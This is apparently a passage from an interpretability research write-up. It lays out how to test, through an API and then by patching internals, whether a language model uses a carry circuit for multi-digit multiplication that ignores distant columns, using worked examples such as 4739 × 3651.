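For 4739 × 3651, the correct carry into the hundred-thousands column is 8. The circuit uses only the two columns to the right, which sum to 71 and 84, so it gets 7.1 + 0.84 = 7.94 and carries 7. Including the columns it ignores would bring the total above 8.

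| Problem | Correct answer | Carry from all columns | Carry from two columns | First three digits the circuit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4738 × 3651 | 17,298,438 | 7 | 7 | 172 |
| 4739 × 3651 | 17,302,089 | 8 | 7 | 172 |
| 4748 × 3651 | 17,334,948 | 8 | 8 | 173 |

The circuit should fail on the second problem and get these digits right in the other two. Under the noisy-carry model, the first two problems should instead cause errors about equally often, because their exact carry potentials, 7.98 and 8.02, are both close to a whole number. Similar error rates on those two problems would therefore count against the proposed circuit.

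Researchers should write down the predicted answers for several hundred such sets before querying the closed model. They should also check that the open model itself makes these errors, since its other components might correct them. If the closed model fails equally often on the first two kinds of problem, it probably doesn't use this circuit. If it shows the predicted difference, the circuit becomes much more plausible, although another mechanism that ignores distant columns would produce the same errors.

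Only someone with access to the model's internals, either at the developer or through a patching service, can settle that. They could run the model on 4739 × 3651 and replace its information about the two nearby columns with the information from 4748 × 3651. The model should then write 173 instead of 172. Replacing only the information about the more distant columns should leave the 172 unchanged.

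Researchers could try the whole procedure on a second large open model, using only its inputs and outputs until the final step, when they would inspect its internals. They would learn how often a prediction that passes an API test also correctly describes the model's internal computation. Without that figure, it's hard to say how strongly a successful API test on Claude or GPT supports a claim about the model's internals.
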